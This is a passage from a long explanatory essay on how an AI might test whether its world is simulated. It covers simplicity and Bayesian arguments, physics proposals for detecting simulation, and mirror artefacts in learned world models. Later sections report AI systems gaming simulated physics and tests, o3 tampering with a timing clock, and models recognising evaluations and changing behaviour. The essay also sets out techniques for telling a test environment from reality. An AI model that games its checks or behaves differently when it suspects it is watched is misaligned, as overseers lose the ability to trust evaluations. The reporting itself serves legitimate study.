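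The test does not show that the AI has reached base reality. It gives a minimum for the computing power outside, but the maximum depends on outside physics, so the one-line reply applies again. A commenter on the sandbox post ran into this problem after claiming confidence that they were not in a simulation written by "agents who are dumber than me". When asked about dull agents with very fast computers, the commenter withdrew the claim for worlds where computing takes almost no resources.

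The AI also has to know how much computing its own mind requires. A language model can look up the size of similar models. An AI raised as a human would look at its simulated brain, which may be unrelated to the program that produces its thoughts.

### Simple laws

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that reality's laws are simple enough to make up a whole world on their own. Computer scientists often measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Under one common rule, each extra bit in that program halves the theory's starting probability.

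To see how this could expose a game, suppose the rules and pictures of a block-building game take 10 million bits to describe (the numbers here are invented). The theory that the game is base reality then costs 10 million bits. The rival theory is that base reality has simple laws, which take 10,000 bits to describe, and that a company on some planet in it wrote the game. If it takes another million bits to single out that planet and company, the rival theory is almost nine million bits shorter and is overwhelmingly favored. For a world like ours, describing an outer world and then locating the simulation in it usually takes more bits than describing our laws once, so the comparison favors base reality.

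The figure of a million bits is uncertain, because nobody knows how to count the bits needed to single out the many accidents of history that led someone to write that particular game. If singling them out took more than 10 million bits, the AI would have to conclude that the game was base reality. The English signs and human-shaped figures in the game help to some extent, because they suggest human makers and any theory of the game has to account for them anyway.

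A more basic problem is that people also simulate simple worlds. One is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. Its only laws are that a live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the AI alignment non-profit ARC, uses this world as its example because it is much simpler than real physics. People have built working computers out of its cells, so it could in principle contain a mind. That mind would find very simple laws and might conclude that it lived in base reality, even though its world was simulated.

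A commenter on the sandbox post recommended that operators build a world with extremely simple rules of its own. Such a world contains no rough copy of our physics, so its inhabitants have no approximations to catch. Another commenter doubted that anyone could find simple rules that would grow a civilisation in a practical number of steps, and warned that a world started from a shortcut would contain traces of it. The post's author answered that our physics already provides the rules and that the simulation could start only a few generations back. That doesn't deal with the traces, because a world three generations old still needs fossils, old starlight and half-decayed uranium, and the operator has to make them all agree without running the history that would have produced them.

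A law that is simple to write down can also take a lot of computing to follow. The basic equation of quantum mechanics fits on one line, but an ordinary computer that follows it exactly for 50 particles with two states each has to keep track of about a million billion numbers. A depth cap, by contrast, makes the law of reflection slightly longer but saves an enormous amount of computing. An AI could look for laws with exceptions that seem to do nothing except save computing, without knowing any outside physics. This is probably the best answer to the one-line reply, because it gives even an AI raised inside a simulation some reason to find the number 12 suspicious.

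Our own world gives mixed results on this test. The speed limit of light would help a simulator, because distant regions cannot affect each other immediately and the program could compute them separately for a while. Quantum mechanics would greatly increase the work for an ordinary computer. *Illusory World Skepticism* considers why an architect would include quantum effects when a world without them would be far less complex, and answers that the architect might choose perplexing laws to deceive the inhabitants. The paper imagines Pandora, a superintelligent AI who gives her simulated world laws nothing like those of her own world.

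The inhabitants cannot rule out Pandora, but if she is as likely to choose one set of laws as another, they cannot use the laws they find as evidence of whether she exists. To learn from their physics whether they are simulated, they need some idea of what simulators usually want.

### Evidence from inside about the world outside

The 0.3 in the Bayesian example has the same weakness. An AI might base it on the graphics programs it knows, most of which limit reflections. But if its whole world is simulated, so are those programs and the people who wrote them, and the programmers outside the simulation may work quite differently. The AI needs outside knowledge of physics to estimate the likelihood for base reality, and of software to estimate the likelihood for simulated worlds.

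Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, raises a related objection to Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. Bostrom relies on evidence about how much computation is physically possible. He also has to treat our evidence as neutral about whether we are simulated, so we can't count the apparent fact that we have physical hands as evidence that we aren't. Birch calls this selective scepticism because Bostrom accepts what we have learned about computers while doubting what we have learned about our own bodies.

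Bostrom has replied that if we are in a simulation, then simulations exist and the conclusion is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument holds. The second half of this reply does not work as it stands, because if we are not simulated, the probability that we are is zero, and sound evidence about computers cannot raise it.

A better version of the argument starts with what the AI knows before it looks at the evidence. Suppose an operator builds one real bathroom and nine simulated copies. Each of the ten rooms contains an AI, a towel of a different colour, and a notice that explains this arrangement and adds that the real room is the one with that room's colour of towel. If an AI that sees a blue towel believes the whole notice, it will conclude that it is in the real bathroom. But an AI in any copy has the same grounds for that conclusion, and before the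 first AI saw its towel, it had no reason to think that blue was more likely to be in the real room than in any of the copies. It should therefore assign a probability of 0.9 to being in a copy.

This AI is also selective, since it believes the notice about the number of rooms but ignores its statement about the towel. Here it has a good reason, because the number is correct in all ten rooms and the statement about the towel is false in nine. If the notices in the copies could also give the wrong number of rooms, the AI would lose that reason and have to rely on what it thought likely before it read anything. So evidence from inside a simulation can support the belief that one is in it, but only given assumptions about how the inside resembles the outside.

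Those assumptions can outweigh almost any observation. Suppose the AI compares a story with no copies of itself to one with a million copies, and considers the second a thousand times less likely. If it counts each copy as a separate chance that it is in the second story, that story becomes a thousand times more likely than the first. Philosophers disagree about whether it should count this way. If it does, a story with enough copies will make it so sure it is simulated that no row of reflections could persuade it otherwise.

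The paper on Pandora also uses evidence from inside to draw a conclusion about the outside. It argues that if we are in a simulation, it runs on a quantum computer, because an ordinary computer would need impossibly large resources to reproduce our physics. The rate at which the required resources grow is a matter of mathematics and may well be the same outside. But what counts as impossibly large depends on the computers available there, and Pandora's inhabitants know nothing about those.

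A language model that controls a robot in Isaac Sim has a much easier problem, because the people who wrote its training text live in the same world as the people who wrote the simulator. The model can rely on that text for both the reflectivity of silver and the usual limits on how many reflections a renderer traces, as long as nobody has changed those values.

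## Physical tests proposed for our own universe

Physicists testing whether our own universe is simulated have no description of physics from outside it to compare with their observations. They have to guess how a simulator would work, calculate what artefact that method would leave, and look for it. Any result, positive or negative, therefore depends on the guess.

### A universe computed on a grid

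The most careful proposal starts from a method physicists use to study the strong nuclear force, which holds protons and atomic nuclei together. The force is too complicated to work out with pen and paper, so physicists replace space and time with a grid of points in a tiny imaginary box and use a supercomputer to calculate the force at those points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what somebody living in a much larger box of this kind would notice.

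In 2012 the simulated boxes were only a few femtometres wide, while a proton is nearly two femtometres across. The computing work grows roughly as *L*⁵/*b*⁶, where *L* is the width of the box and *b* is the distance between neighbouring points. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the work by 32, and halving the spacing multiplies it by 64. Beane and colleagues assumed that computing power would keep growing exponentially and extended the historical trend to boxes the size of a cell, then of a human being. They took this as a reason to look for evidence that our own universe is such a simulation.

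They assumed a simulator who works as we do, with a cubic grid and a conventional computer. They also assumed that our universe is an early attempt that uses the formula for matter that needs the least computation. That formula uses the difference between neighbouring points to estimate how a field changes, which leaves errors proportional to *b*. Physicists now routinely add a term that cancels these errors, but an early simulator might not have done so.

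The uncorrected errors would slightly change the magnetism of electrons and of muons, their heavier relatives. In 2012 the measured magnetism of the muon differed from theory by 3.6 standard deviations. If the grid caused the whole difference, *b* would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ metres. But two independent measurements of the strength of electromagnetism agreed so closely that *b* had to be below about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ metres, so this kind of grid could hardly explain the muon result. The discrepancy has since disappeared, as the prediction theorists adopted in 2025, which relies on grid calculations, agrees with experiment.

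### Cosmic rays and the shape of a cube

The tightest limit comes from cosmic rays and holds even if the simulator used the corrected formula. A wave on a grid cannot have a wavelength shorter than two steps, just as a picture cannot show stripes narrower than a pixel. A particle's wavelength shrinks as its energy grows, so the grid sets a maximum energy of roughly 1/*b* in the units particle physicists use.

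Cosmic rays are particles that hit the atmosphere from space, and a few arrive with about 10²⁰ electronvolts, or 16 joules, each. The grid must be fine enough to allow such energies, so Beane and colleagues put 1/*b* at 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts (GeV) or more, which means a spacing of at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. The grid could be much finer than this limit, since the Planck length, at which physicists expect the usual picture of space to fail, is a hundred million times smaller.

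A grid also has directions, whereas smooth space looks the same however an experimenter turns the apparatus. For a photon with momentum *p* well below 1/*b*, the formula that Beane and colleagues use reduces to

*E*² ≈ *p*² − (*b*²/12)(*p*⁴ + *p*ₓ⁴ + *p*ᵧ⁴ + *p*_z⁴),

in units where the speed of light is 1. Here *p*ₓ, *p*ᵧ and *p*_z are the parts of the momentum along the three axes of the grid. If *b* is zero, the energy equals the momentum in every direction. On a grid, the last three terms add up to *p*⁴ for a photon that travels along an axis, but only to *p*⁴/3 for one that travels along the diagonal of a cube. The bracket is therefore half as large again along an axis.

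With the coarsest grid the limit allows, this would change the energy of a particle in the Large Hadron Collider by less than one part in 10¹⁵. At energies close to 1/*b*, the change would reach several percent. The most energetic cosmic rays would then show the symmetry of a cube, with six special directions along the axes and eight others towards the corners.

Other tests of Einstein's relativity are far more precise, and some show that different particles have the same top speed to about one part in 10²¹. But those tests assume that each kind of particle has a fixed top speed. On a grid the speed depends on momentum, so Beane and colleagues argue that the results do not apply directly to a grid.

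A finer grid is much harder to detect because cosmic rays lose energy on their way to us. Above roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, protons collide with faint microwaves left over from the early universe, and few stay above that energy over a long journey. If the grid's maximum energy is much higher than this, hardly any particle gets close enough to it to show the cubic pattern. Similarly, reflections in dim facing mirrors fade before they reach a high depth cap.

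Later measurements of cosmic rays have found patterns in the sky, but not a cubic one. In 2017 the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina reported that cosmic rays above 8 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts arrive more often from one side of the sky than from the other, with a variation of about 6.5 percent around the average. A cubic pattern looks the same in opposite directions, so it cannot produce this difference. The Telescope Array in Utah has reported an excess of cosmic rays from a single patch of the northern sky, which is not a cubic pattern either.

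These data cannot rule out a weak cubic pattern. Auger's detectors cover 3,000 square kilometres, but they recorded fewer than a hundred rays above 10²⁰ electronvolts in their first 17 years. The measurements also suggest that many of the most energetic rays are nuclei heavier than protons. The galaxy's magnetic field bends the paths of these nuclei more, which would smear the pattern. Heavy nuclei may also weaken the limit on *b*. Beane and colleagues treated every particle as following the same formula, but an iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons. If the grid's maximum applies to each of them separately, the limit on 1/*b* could be up to 56 times lower.

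If Auger did find a cubic pattern, it would be a major discovery in physics, but it would be evidence of a grid and not necessarily of a simulation. Physicists have considered theories in which real space consists of separate points, and the formula for the photon's energy would be the same in those theories, so the Duhem-Quine problem arises again. By Bayes' rule, the pattern would favour a simulation only to the extent that grids are more common in simulated worlds than in real ones, and nobody knows how common they are in either.

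Finding no cubic pattern rules out very little. Beane and colleagues think simulations after the very earliest are unlikely to use the uncorrected formula, and they note that a grid of another shape would leave a different pattern. They point out that a simulator with finite resources must use a grid spacing above zero, so discovery always remains possible in principle. In practice, the microwaves would hide the grid if its spacing were small enough.

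### Catching detail computed on demand

A simulator that fills in detail only when somebody looks may not need a grid. Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) assumed such a simulator in *On testing the simulation theory* and proposed using the double-slit experiment to detect it.

In that experiment, physicists send photons one at a time through a plate with two slits. After many photons, the screen behind the plate shows stripes, as if each photon had passed through both slits and interfered with itself. If a detector registers which slit each photon took, the stripes disappear. According to quantum theory, they disappear as soon as the photon leaves a trace in anything, whether or not a person could ever read it. Campbell and colleagues suppose that a detector is merely part of the program. In their theory, the stripes disappear only if an observer who looks at the screen can also find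 out which slit each photon took.

The simplest test Campbell and colleagues propose is to leave the detectors on and unplug the cable to the recorder. They predict that interference stripes will appear, while quantum theory predicts none. Related evidence already favours quantum theory. In 2004 physicists in Vienna heated large carbon molecules with a laser until they glowed, and the interference faded, although nobody collected the emitted light that could have revealed the molecules' paths. A defender of the proposal could reply that the light left a readable trace somewhere in the laboratory. But the same reply would also explain away an absence of stripes in the test with the unplugged cable.

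In another version, the experimenter stores the screen data and the slit data on separate USB drives, then destroys a random half of the slit drives before anyone reads the screen drives. The theory predicts stripes only on the screen drives whose matching slit drives were destroyed, while quantum theory predicts no stripes on any screen drive.

The other proposals use pairs of entangled photons, whose properties are linked. One photon hits the screen, and its partner goes to detectors that either reveal the slit or make that information unrecoverable, which physicists call erasing it. Campbell and colleagues calculate that the position *x* of the first photon could predict the fate of the second. If the stripes are a distance *a* apart, the chance that the slit information survives would be

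1 / (1 + 2 cos²(π*x*/*a*)),

which varies between one third and certainty. This treats all the erased photons as one set of stripes. When physicists published the original experiment in 2000, the erased photons formed two sets, and the bright stripes of one fell on the dark stripes of the other. Together they show no stripes, and the chance is one half everywhere.

Campbell and colleagues' most ambitious test adds a delay of about a minute and a switch. The experimenter sees where the first photon lands and only then decides whether to record the slit information. They prove that the pattern on the screen cannot depend on this later choice. Suppose it did, and the experimenter recorded the slit information only when the photon landed in a bright band. Photons in the bright bands would then follow the pattern without stripes, which puts 50 percent of photons there. Photons outside the bands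 would follow the pattern with stripes, which puts 18 percent there. These shares add up to only 68 percent, but they would have to add up to 100 percent because every photon lands either inside or outside a bright band.

The proof is correct, but the proposed interpretation of the possible results is wrong. It treats a screen that never shows stripes, however the experimenter sets the switch, as a strong sign of a simulation. Quantum theory predicts the same result for entangled photons, because stripes appear only after the experimenter sorts the photons that hit the screen by what happened to their partners. The result expected from ordinary physics would therefore be mistaken for evidence of a simulation.

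They said in 2017 that nobody had run the experiment with the switch. Nobody appears to have published a result since then for any of the tests in the form they proposed. Storing a single photon for a minute would be hard, but they suggest that a microprocessor could operate the switch after a much shorter delay. The tests with the cable and the USB drives need only ordinary equipment and would be worth running, if only because the two theories predict different outcomes.

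### The energy needed to run a universe

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) asked whether anyone could have the resources to run the simulation, assuming that the simulator's universe has the same physics as ours. He did not look for artefacts.

Black-hole physics sets a limit on how much information fits into a region of space. For a region of radius *R* that contains a total energy *E*, including the energy in its mass, Vazza uses

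*I* = 2π*ER* / (*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *c* the speed of light. He combines this with the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the computer's temperature. He sets *T* to 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space today.

| What Vazza simulates | Finest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Minimum energy (joules) |
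|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.55 × 10⁵² |
| Earth, coarse version | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules, so just loading a full copy of it would take more than 10³⁰ times the energy available. Loading the Earth in full detail would take about as much energy as pulling the Milky Way apart, and each further time step would take roughly the same amount.

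The coarse Earth is worth considering because the Sun gives off enough energy in two minutes to load it. Vazza based its level of detail on neutrinos, particles that usually pass straight through the planet. Detectors have recorded some with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, and he requires the simulation to resolve their wavelength everywhere inside the Earth. The simulation must then advance in steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even a black hole computing as fast as physics allows would take between one million and a hundred million years to simulate one second.

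That requirement is hard to justify. A simulator could move a neutrino in one jump, as a ray tracer does with light, and add detail only on the rare occasions when it hits something. Vazza's coarse Earth needs about 4 × 10⁸² operations for each simulated second. Bostrom's 2003 estimate for all human thought in history is far lower, at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, because he considered simulating minds and only as much of their surroundings as they would notice. Vazza replies to such shortcuts that people share one world, and that keeping it consistent under experiments soon requires a detailed Earth. Consistency does require computation, but he does not show that it requires a full model of the planet's core.

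He concedes that his limits do not apply to a simulation of a single mind, or to an outer universe with different laws. He also generated a million imaginary universes with random values for six physical constants. In some of them, a simulator could run the coarse simulation of Earth in real time with about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces.

Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* in the same journal. An accompanying essay, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, accepts that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar one, but argues that this does not affect the basic premise of Bostrom's hypothesis. In a post that April, Vazza (2026) joked that the two sides could go on forever telling each other they had missed the point, and said he stood by his view. Vazza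 has a strong case that a universe like ours could not simulate a complete copy of ours, but no case against a larger universe simulating it.

### The claim that no program could do it

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim to rule out every simulated universe, however powerful the computer. They argue from logic and report no new measurements.

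Faizal and colleagues assume that a complete theory of physics would consist of a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving results. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind that can express enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues identify such statements with physical facts, for example the exact microscopic state of a black hole. Since no mechanical procedure can derive these facts, they conclude that nature must contain something non-algorithmic that settles them. Every simulation follows an algorithm, so it would leave this part of nature out.

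Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replied that running a set of rules does not require proving everything about them. In the Game of Life, for example, no program can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, yet a laptop can easily run the game because each step follows from simple rules. The same is true of the mirror computer of Reif and colleagues. Redden wrote his comment as a personal project, but the objection is correct. For their argument to hold, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process that has to solve an unsolvable problem before it can take its next step, and nobody has found one.

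Their examples from physics do not supply it. They cite a theorem that no program can determine, for every possible quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. The theorem concerns infinitely large materials, whereas for a finite sample described by finitely many quantum states, a program can calculate the energies to any accuracy, given enough time. The preprint *Timeless Projection and Counterspace* adds that a simulation only has to approximate what observers can measure, not compute every truth about the deepest level of reality.

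The journal that published the paper has since printed friendlier responses. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, largely supports it. *Discussion on Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* accepts that the universe cannot be a simulation, but recommends giving up the search for a complete theory. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything"*, explain that their argument does not depend on human minds, because nature itself makes non-algorithmic truths real. Redden asked them to support this last claim with evidence. Against Professional Philosophy's *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) credits them with a useful reminder of how far undecidability reaches, but compares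 their appeal to "non-algorithmic understanding" with theology.

Even if they were right about nature, the conclusion would not hold for every simulator, because an outer world that also contained non-algorithmic processes might have machines that use them.

### A universe of finitely many qubits

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made a similar attempt to refute the simulation hypothesis. She argued that relativity almost rules it out, because a program built from separate bits would not reproduce relativity's smooth symmetries. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed with her that the hypothesis explains nothing, but wrote that people should "blame it for being unfalsifiable rather than for being falsified".

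He relied on the same black-hole physics that Vazza later used. If it is right, a region of space with a finite surface has a finite number of distinguishable states, so a finite number of qubits, the units of information in a quantum computer, can describe it. The limit is about 10⁶⁹ qubits per square metre of surface. Everything we can ever observe would fit into about 10¹²² qubits, provided the expansion of the universe continues as it seems to. A quantum computer of that size could simulate it, and a conventional computer could do so to high precision in about 2 to the power of 10¹²² steps.

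These numbers are absurd for a machine in our universe, so Vazza could use similar ones as a refutation. Aaronson was thinking of a machine outside our universe, and we cannot put a limit on the size of such a machine. He also pointed to work by Jordan, Lee and Preskill, who showed that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate certain theories of particles and fields on a grid. He argued that with a fine enough grid, nobody inside the simulation could tell the difference.

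Hossenfelder replied under Aaronson's post that she had not called a simulation impossible. She meant that nobody knows how to build our physics from qubits, and that people who claim we live in a simulation should first show that it can be done. This is a fair demand, because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity and Aaronson's count depends on what they expect from one. But the lack of a complete theory does not refute the simulation hypothesis.

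Several popular arguments mistakenly treat known physics as evidence for a simulation. The Conversation's *How to test if we're living in a computer simulation* describes our world as pixelated, claiming that quantum mechanics has a smallest unit of length and time. Standard quantum mechanics has no such units. It restricts an electron in an atom to certain energies, but the electron can be anywhere in continuous space. In 2025 the physicist Melvin Vopson derived Newton's law of gravity from a principle about information and presented it as possible evidence of a computational universe. Vopson reports in *Response to Sabine Hossenfelder's Commentary on Vopson's Paper* (2025) that Hossenfelder accused him of mathematical errors. Even a flawless derivation of Newton's law would predict the same motion as the law itself, so it could not distinguish a simulated world from a real one.

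A test could still detect a simulator with limited computing power. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced civilisations, suggests looking for evidence that nature avoids states that would take too much computing. The evidence so far suggests that it doesn't. The review cites a 2017 finding by Ringel and Kovrizhin that the computing needed to simulate a particular quantum Hall effect grows exponentially with the number of particles. Quantum Hall effects, which occur when electrons move in a thin layer in a strong magnetic field, are nevertheless seen in laboratories.

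This is limited evidence against a simulator with a conventional computer not much larger than our universe, because Ringel and Kovrizhin's result covers only one widely used family of methods. It is not evidence against a simulator with a quantum computer. Even a process too hard for quantum computers would not rule out a simulation. As Stephen Jordan pointed out in a comment on Aaronson's post, believers could reply that the computer outside is exponentially larger than our universe.

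## How AI systems have in fact handled simulated worlds

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI agent set up two mirrors, or any other physical apparatus, to test whether its world was simulated. The nearest case is from 2026, when a language model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and came to the wrong conclusion.

Agents carry out physics experiments in simulated worlds when asked to. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes PhyBench, a laboratory inside Isaac Sim where an agent uses a robot arm to measure quantities such as spring stiffness or the strength of gravity. The agent designs the procedure, and the evaluator compares the agent's result with a value it never saw. In DiscoverPhysics, one of the environments used in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), the laws of motion deliberately differ from ours, so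 an agent can't rely on remembered textbook physics. It has to run at least two rounds of experiments and then explain the world's physics in prose.

These tasks exercise the skill that the mirror test needs, but the agent doesn't have to work out whether its world is simulated, since the right answer in PhyBench is a number that somebody gave the simulator. The instruments also limit what an agent can detect. PhyBench updates some of its apparatus 240 times a second, but the recorder in one experiment takes only 120 readings a second, so the agent sees every other update and cannot tell how finely the program divides time.

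### Faults in simulated physics

Long before language models, programs that learn by trial and error found mistakes in simulated physics that the simulators' developers had missed. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected such stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The programs in these stories imitate evolution by making many random variants of a creature or controller, keeping those with the best scores, and varying them again.

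In one simulator, swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast. The simulator made a small error at each time step, and the twitching turned these errors into free energy that drove the creatures through the water at impossible speeds. In another, a controller that was supposed to bring a landing aircraft to a gentle stop applied a force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, and the controller got a perfect score for a landing that would have wrecked a real plane.

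OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents of 2019 found faults in their simulated world through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Two teams played in a world built on the physics simulator MuJoCo. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls on ramps. Later the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them across the floor, because the simulator let an agent push itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. Some hiders pushed the ramps through the outer wall, where the seekers couldn't use them.

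AI systems can exploit these faults without any belief about simulation. In all of a seeker's experience, boxes move with their riders. Riding a box earns reward, so training makes riding more likely, and no step of the process compares this world with another one. If an engineer copied the twitching swimmer into a real robot, the robot would probably twitch and go nowhere, as one would expect if evolution had adapted the swimmer to the fault as though it were a law of nature.

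A program can behave differently in a test without believing that it is in one. Another story in the collection comes from Charles Ofria, who studied short computer programs that copy themselves and wanted to keep them from copying faster. He ran each new mutant alone in a separate test environment and deleted it if it had sped up. After a while the population sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test environment's inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same kind of inputs as the main environment, and programs evolved that used their faster routines only at random, so some passed the test. An operator who sees an agent behave well in a test and badly outside it therefore can't conclude that the agent worked out where it was.

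Most recent published cases involve the software around a task, not simulated physics. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the clock used to time it. Faults in simulated physics are harder to catch. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) points out that a wrongly modelled joint can make an agent in a simulated household appear to succeed, and an error in how objects touch can make it appear to fail. If the judge reads the result from the simulator's own records, it can't distinguish a success caused by a fault from one achieved through skill.

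### Mirrors drawn by a neural network

A learned world model is a neural network, trained on a great deal of video, that produces the next frame from the previous ones and the agent's latest action. Unlike a renderer, it doesn't store a mirror as an object with a position and a reflectivity. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user can walk around in, at 24 frames a second.

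In a common design called diffusion, each picture starts as random noise. The network learned during training to remove noise that had been added to pictures, and it now removes noise in several steps, guided by the earlier frames. If those frames show a bathroom, the noise above the basin tends to turn into a mirror with a room in it, because the training videos showed such reflections above basins. The network does not trace light rays, so a correct reflection means either that training has given it some internal stand-in for the geometry or that the training videos included many similar bathrooms.

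Such a world has no cap on reflection depth, because the network doesn't count reflections. Generating an image of facing mirrors takes about as much computation as generating one of a blank wall. The network may well draw a long, greenish tunnel of frames, since people like to film such tunnels, but no rule makes the fifth reflection match the fourth, or either of them match the room.

Image and video generators are known to fail even at the first reflection. *MirrorVerse* (2025) placed a slightly rotated chair in front of a mirror, and an existing image generator drew a reflection that faced the wrong way, as if the chair had been copied and pasted onto the glass. *MirrorWorld* (2026) compared methods that fill in the mirrors in a video. One added shelves and people unrelated to the room. VACE, a general video model, showed two framed pictures in the mirror where the room had one painting,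 and reflected clothes that could not have been visible from that position. Methods that process each frame separately also produced reflections that changed from frame to frame.

Both works present their own improved methods alongside selected examples of rival methods going wrong. The examples are good evidence of which kinds of error occur, but not of how often. Both works also suggest that an operator can reduce the errors by training a network specifically on mirrors.

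Broader tests of physics have found that a video can look right and still get the physics wrong. In early 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real events, gave video generators the opening of each film, and compared the generated continuations with the rest of the footage. A score of 100 meant that a continuation matched the footage as closely as a second take of the same event would. The best model scored about 30, and OpenAI's Sora, which made the most convincing videos, scored about 10. Those models are old now, so little can be inferred from their scores about current ones, but a convincing video is still poor evidence of correct physics.

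An AI in a learned world should therefore compare things that have to agree, such as a reflection's apparent distance and how far it shifts when the AI moves, instead of counting reflections. Suppose the AI and a lamp are each a metre from a mirror, so the reflected lamp appears 2 metres away. If the AI steps 10 centimetres to the side, the reflection should shift by about 6 pixels in a picture 256 pixels wide with a 90-degree view. If the network had in effect pasted the reflection onto the glass, the shift would be about 13 pixels. This test works with a camera too coarse for counting mirror frames.

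The AI can also test the world without a mirror, by leaving something in the bathroom and coming back later. Google DeepMind said at launch that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reaches back about a minute. If the AI's memory lasts longer than the simulation's, it could find that the towel had changed colour while it was away.

Van Holland, Weinmann and colleagues (2025) automated a similar comparison in *NeRFs are Mirror Detectors*, but used it to find mirrors in photographs of a real place. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a small network trained on pictures of one scene taken from many known positions. It gives a colour and a density for every point in space, and the program combines these values along a line of sight to get the colour of a pixel. The standard version does not model reflection, so it reconstructs a second room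 behind the glass, as if the mirror were a window.

After this first round of training, most of the scene looks right, but the mirrors still differ visibly from the photographs. The method scores each pixel by how closely the rendered image matches the photograph around it and how uncertain its depth is. It places the pixels with suspicious scores in three-dimensional space and fits simple shapes to them, which locates the mirrors without anyone marking them by hand. A second round of training then reflects rays off those shapes.

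An AI could apply the same idea to its own world by checking whether its views of a house fit a single three-dimensional scene. Pictures of a real house do, except at mirrors, windows and other shiny surfaces. If a network draws the house frame by frame, the walls and furniture may drift too, and the misfit would spread far beyond the mirrors. A ray-traced house would pass this test because the program draws every frame from the same stored scene. An AI that didn't know how its world was drawn would therefore need both this test and the reflection count.

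An AI needs less knowledge of physics from outside its world to compare a mirror with the room in front of it than to count reflections. If one painting in the room appears as two in the mirror, the reflection conflicts with other things the AI sees in the same world. But an AI raised in that world might still treat mirrors like clouds and flames, as things that never look the same twice.

### What makes language models suspicious

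Language models are trained on text about physics and computer graphics, which should make them good at detecting oddities in a simulated world. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. They usually measure it by searching the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which misses anything the model detects but doesn't write down.

The safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of test cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. They also found that suspecting a test led models to take fewer covert actions against their instructions. METR had found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in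 *If Anyone Builds It*.

Models can also recognise tests when asked. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

All of that concerns text. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) is closer to the bathroom example. In it, six language models that can also read images controlled a robot arm in Isaac Sim. They saw rendered camera pictures and issued one command at a time. Each of the eleven tasks paired a harmless request with a danger in the scene, such as lighting a candle a few centimetres below a curtain. For comparison, the models also got the same tasks as single questions, either in text alone or with a picture.

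Where their reasoning was visible, the models suspected a test in 19 percent of the single-question episodes but in only 6 percent of the episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. They rarely remarked that the scene was simulated, although it was plainly not a photograph. The story made them more suspicious than the picture did. In early versions of the benchmark, models that met a danger straight away often suspected a test, so Alt added one or two ordinary chores before the danger.

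One task tested whether the models could tell an object from a picture of it. The robot had to fetch a mug that was only an image on a monitor, and grasping at it would damage the screen. The models chose the harmful action in 4 of 60 episodes when they were shown a picture of the scene and just had to say what a robot should do, but reached for the image in 30 of 60 when they controlled the simulated arm.

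These results may understate what the models could notice, because Alt ran them with little reasoning, showed them only the camera images from their last three turns, and did not pass their earlier reasoning back to them. Those conditions make it hard for a model to accumulate evidence from small discrepancies. Still, the models carried on with their chores even though nobody had told them to ignore the rendering.

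In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026), language models ran the life support of a simulated lunar base. In early runs, agents worked out that the base was a simulation, partly from physical cues. All the equipment read zero on the first shift because the plant had never run, and two readings in the same shift carried the same time, as if the clock had stopped while the agent was thinking. The crew's placeholder names were another clue.

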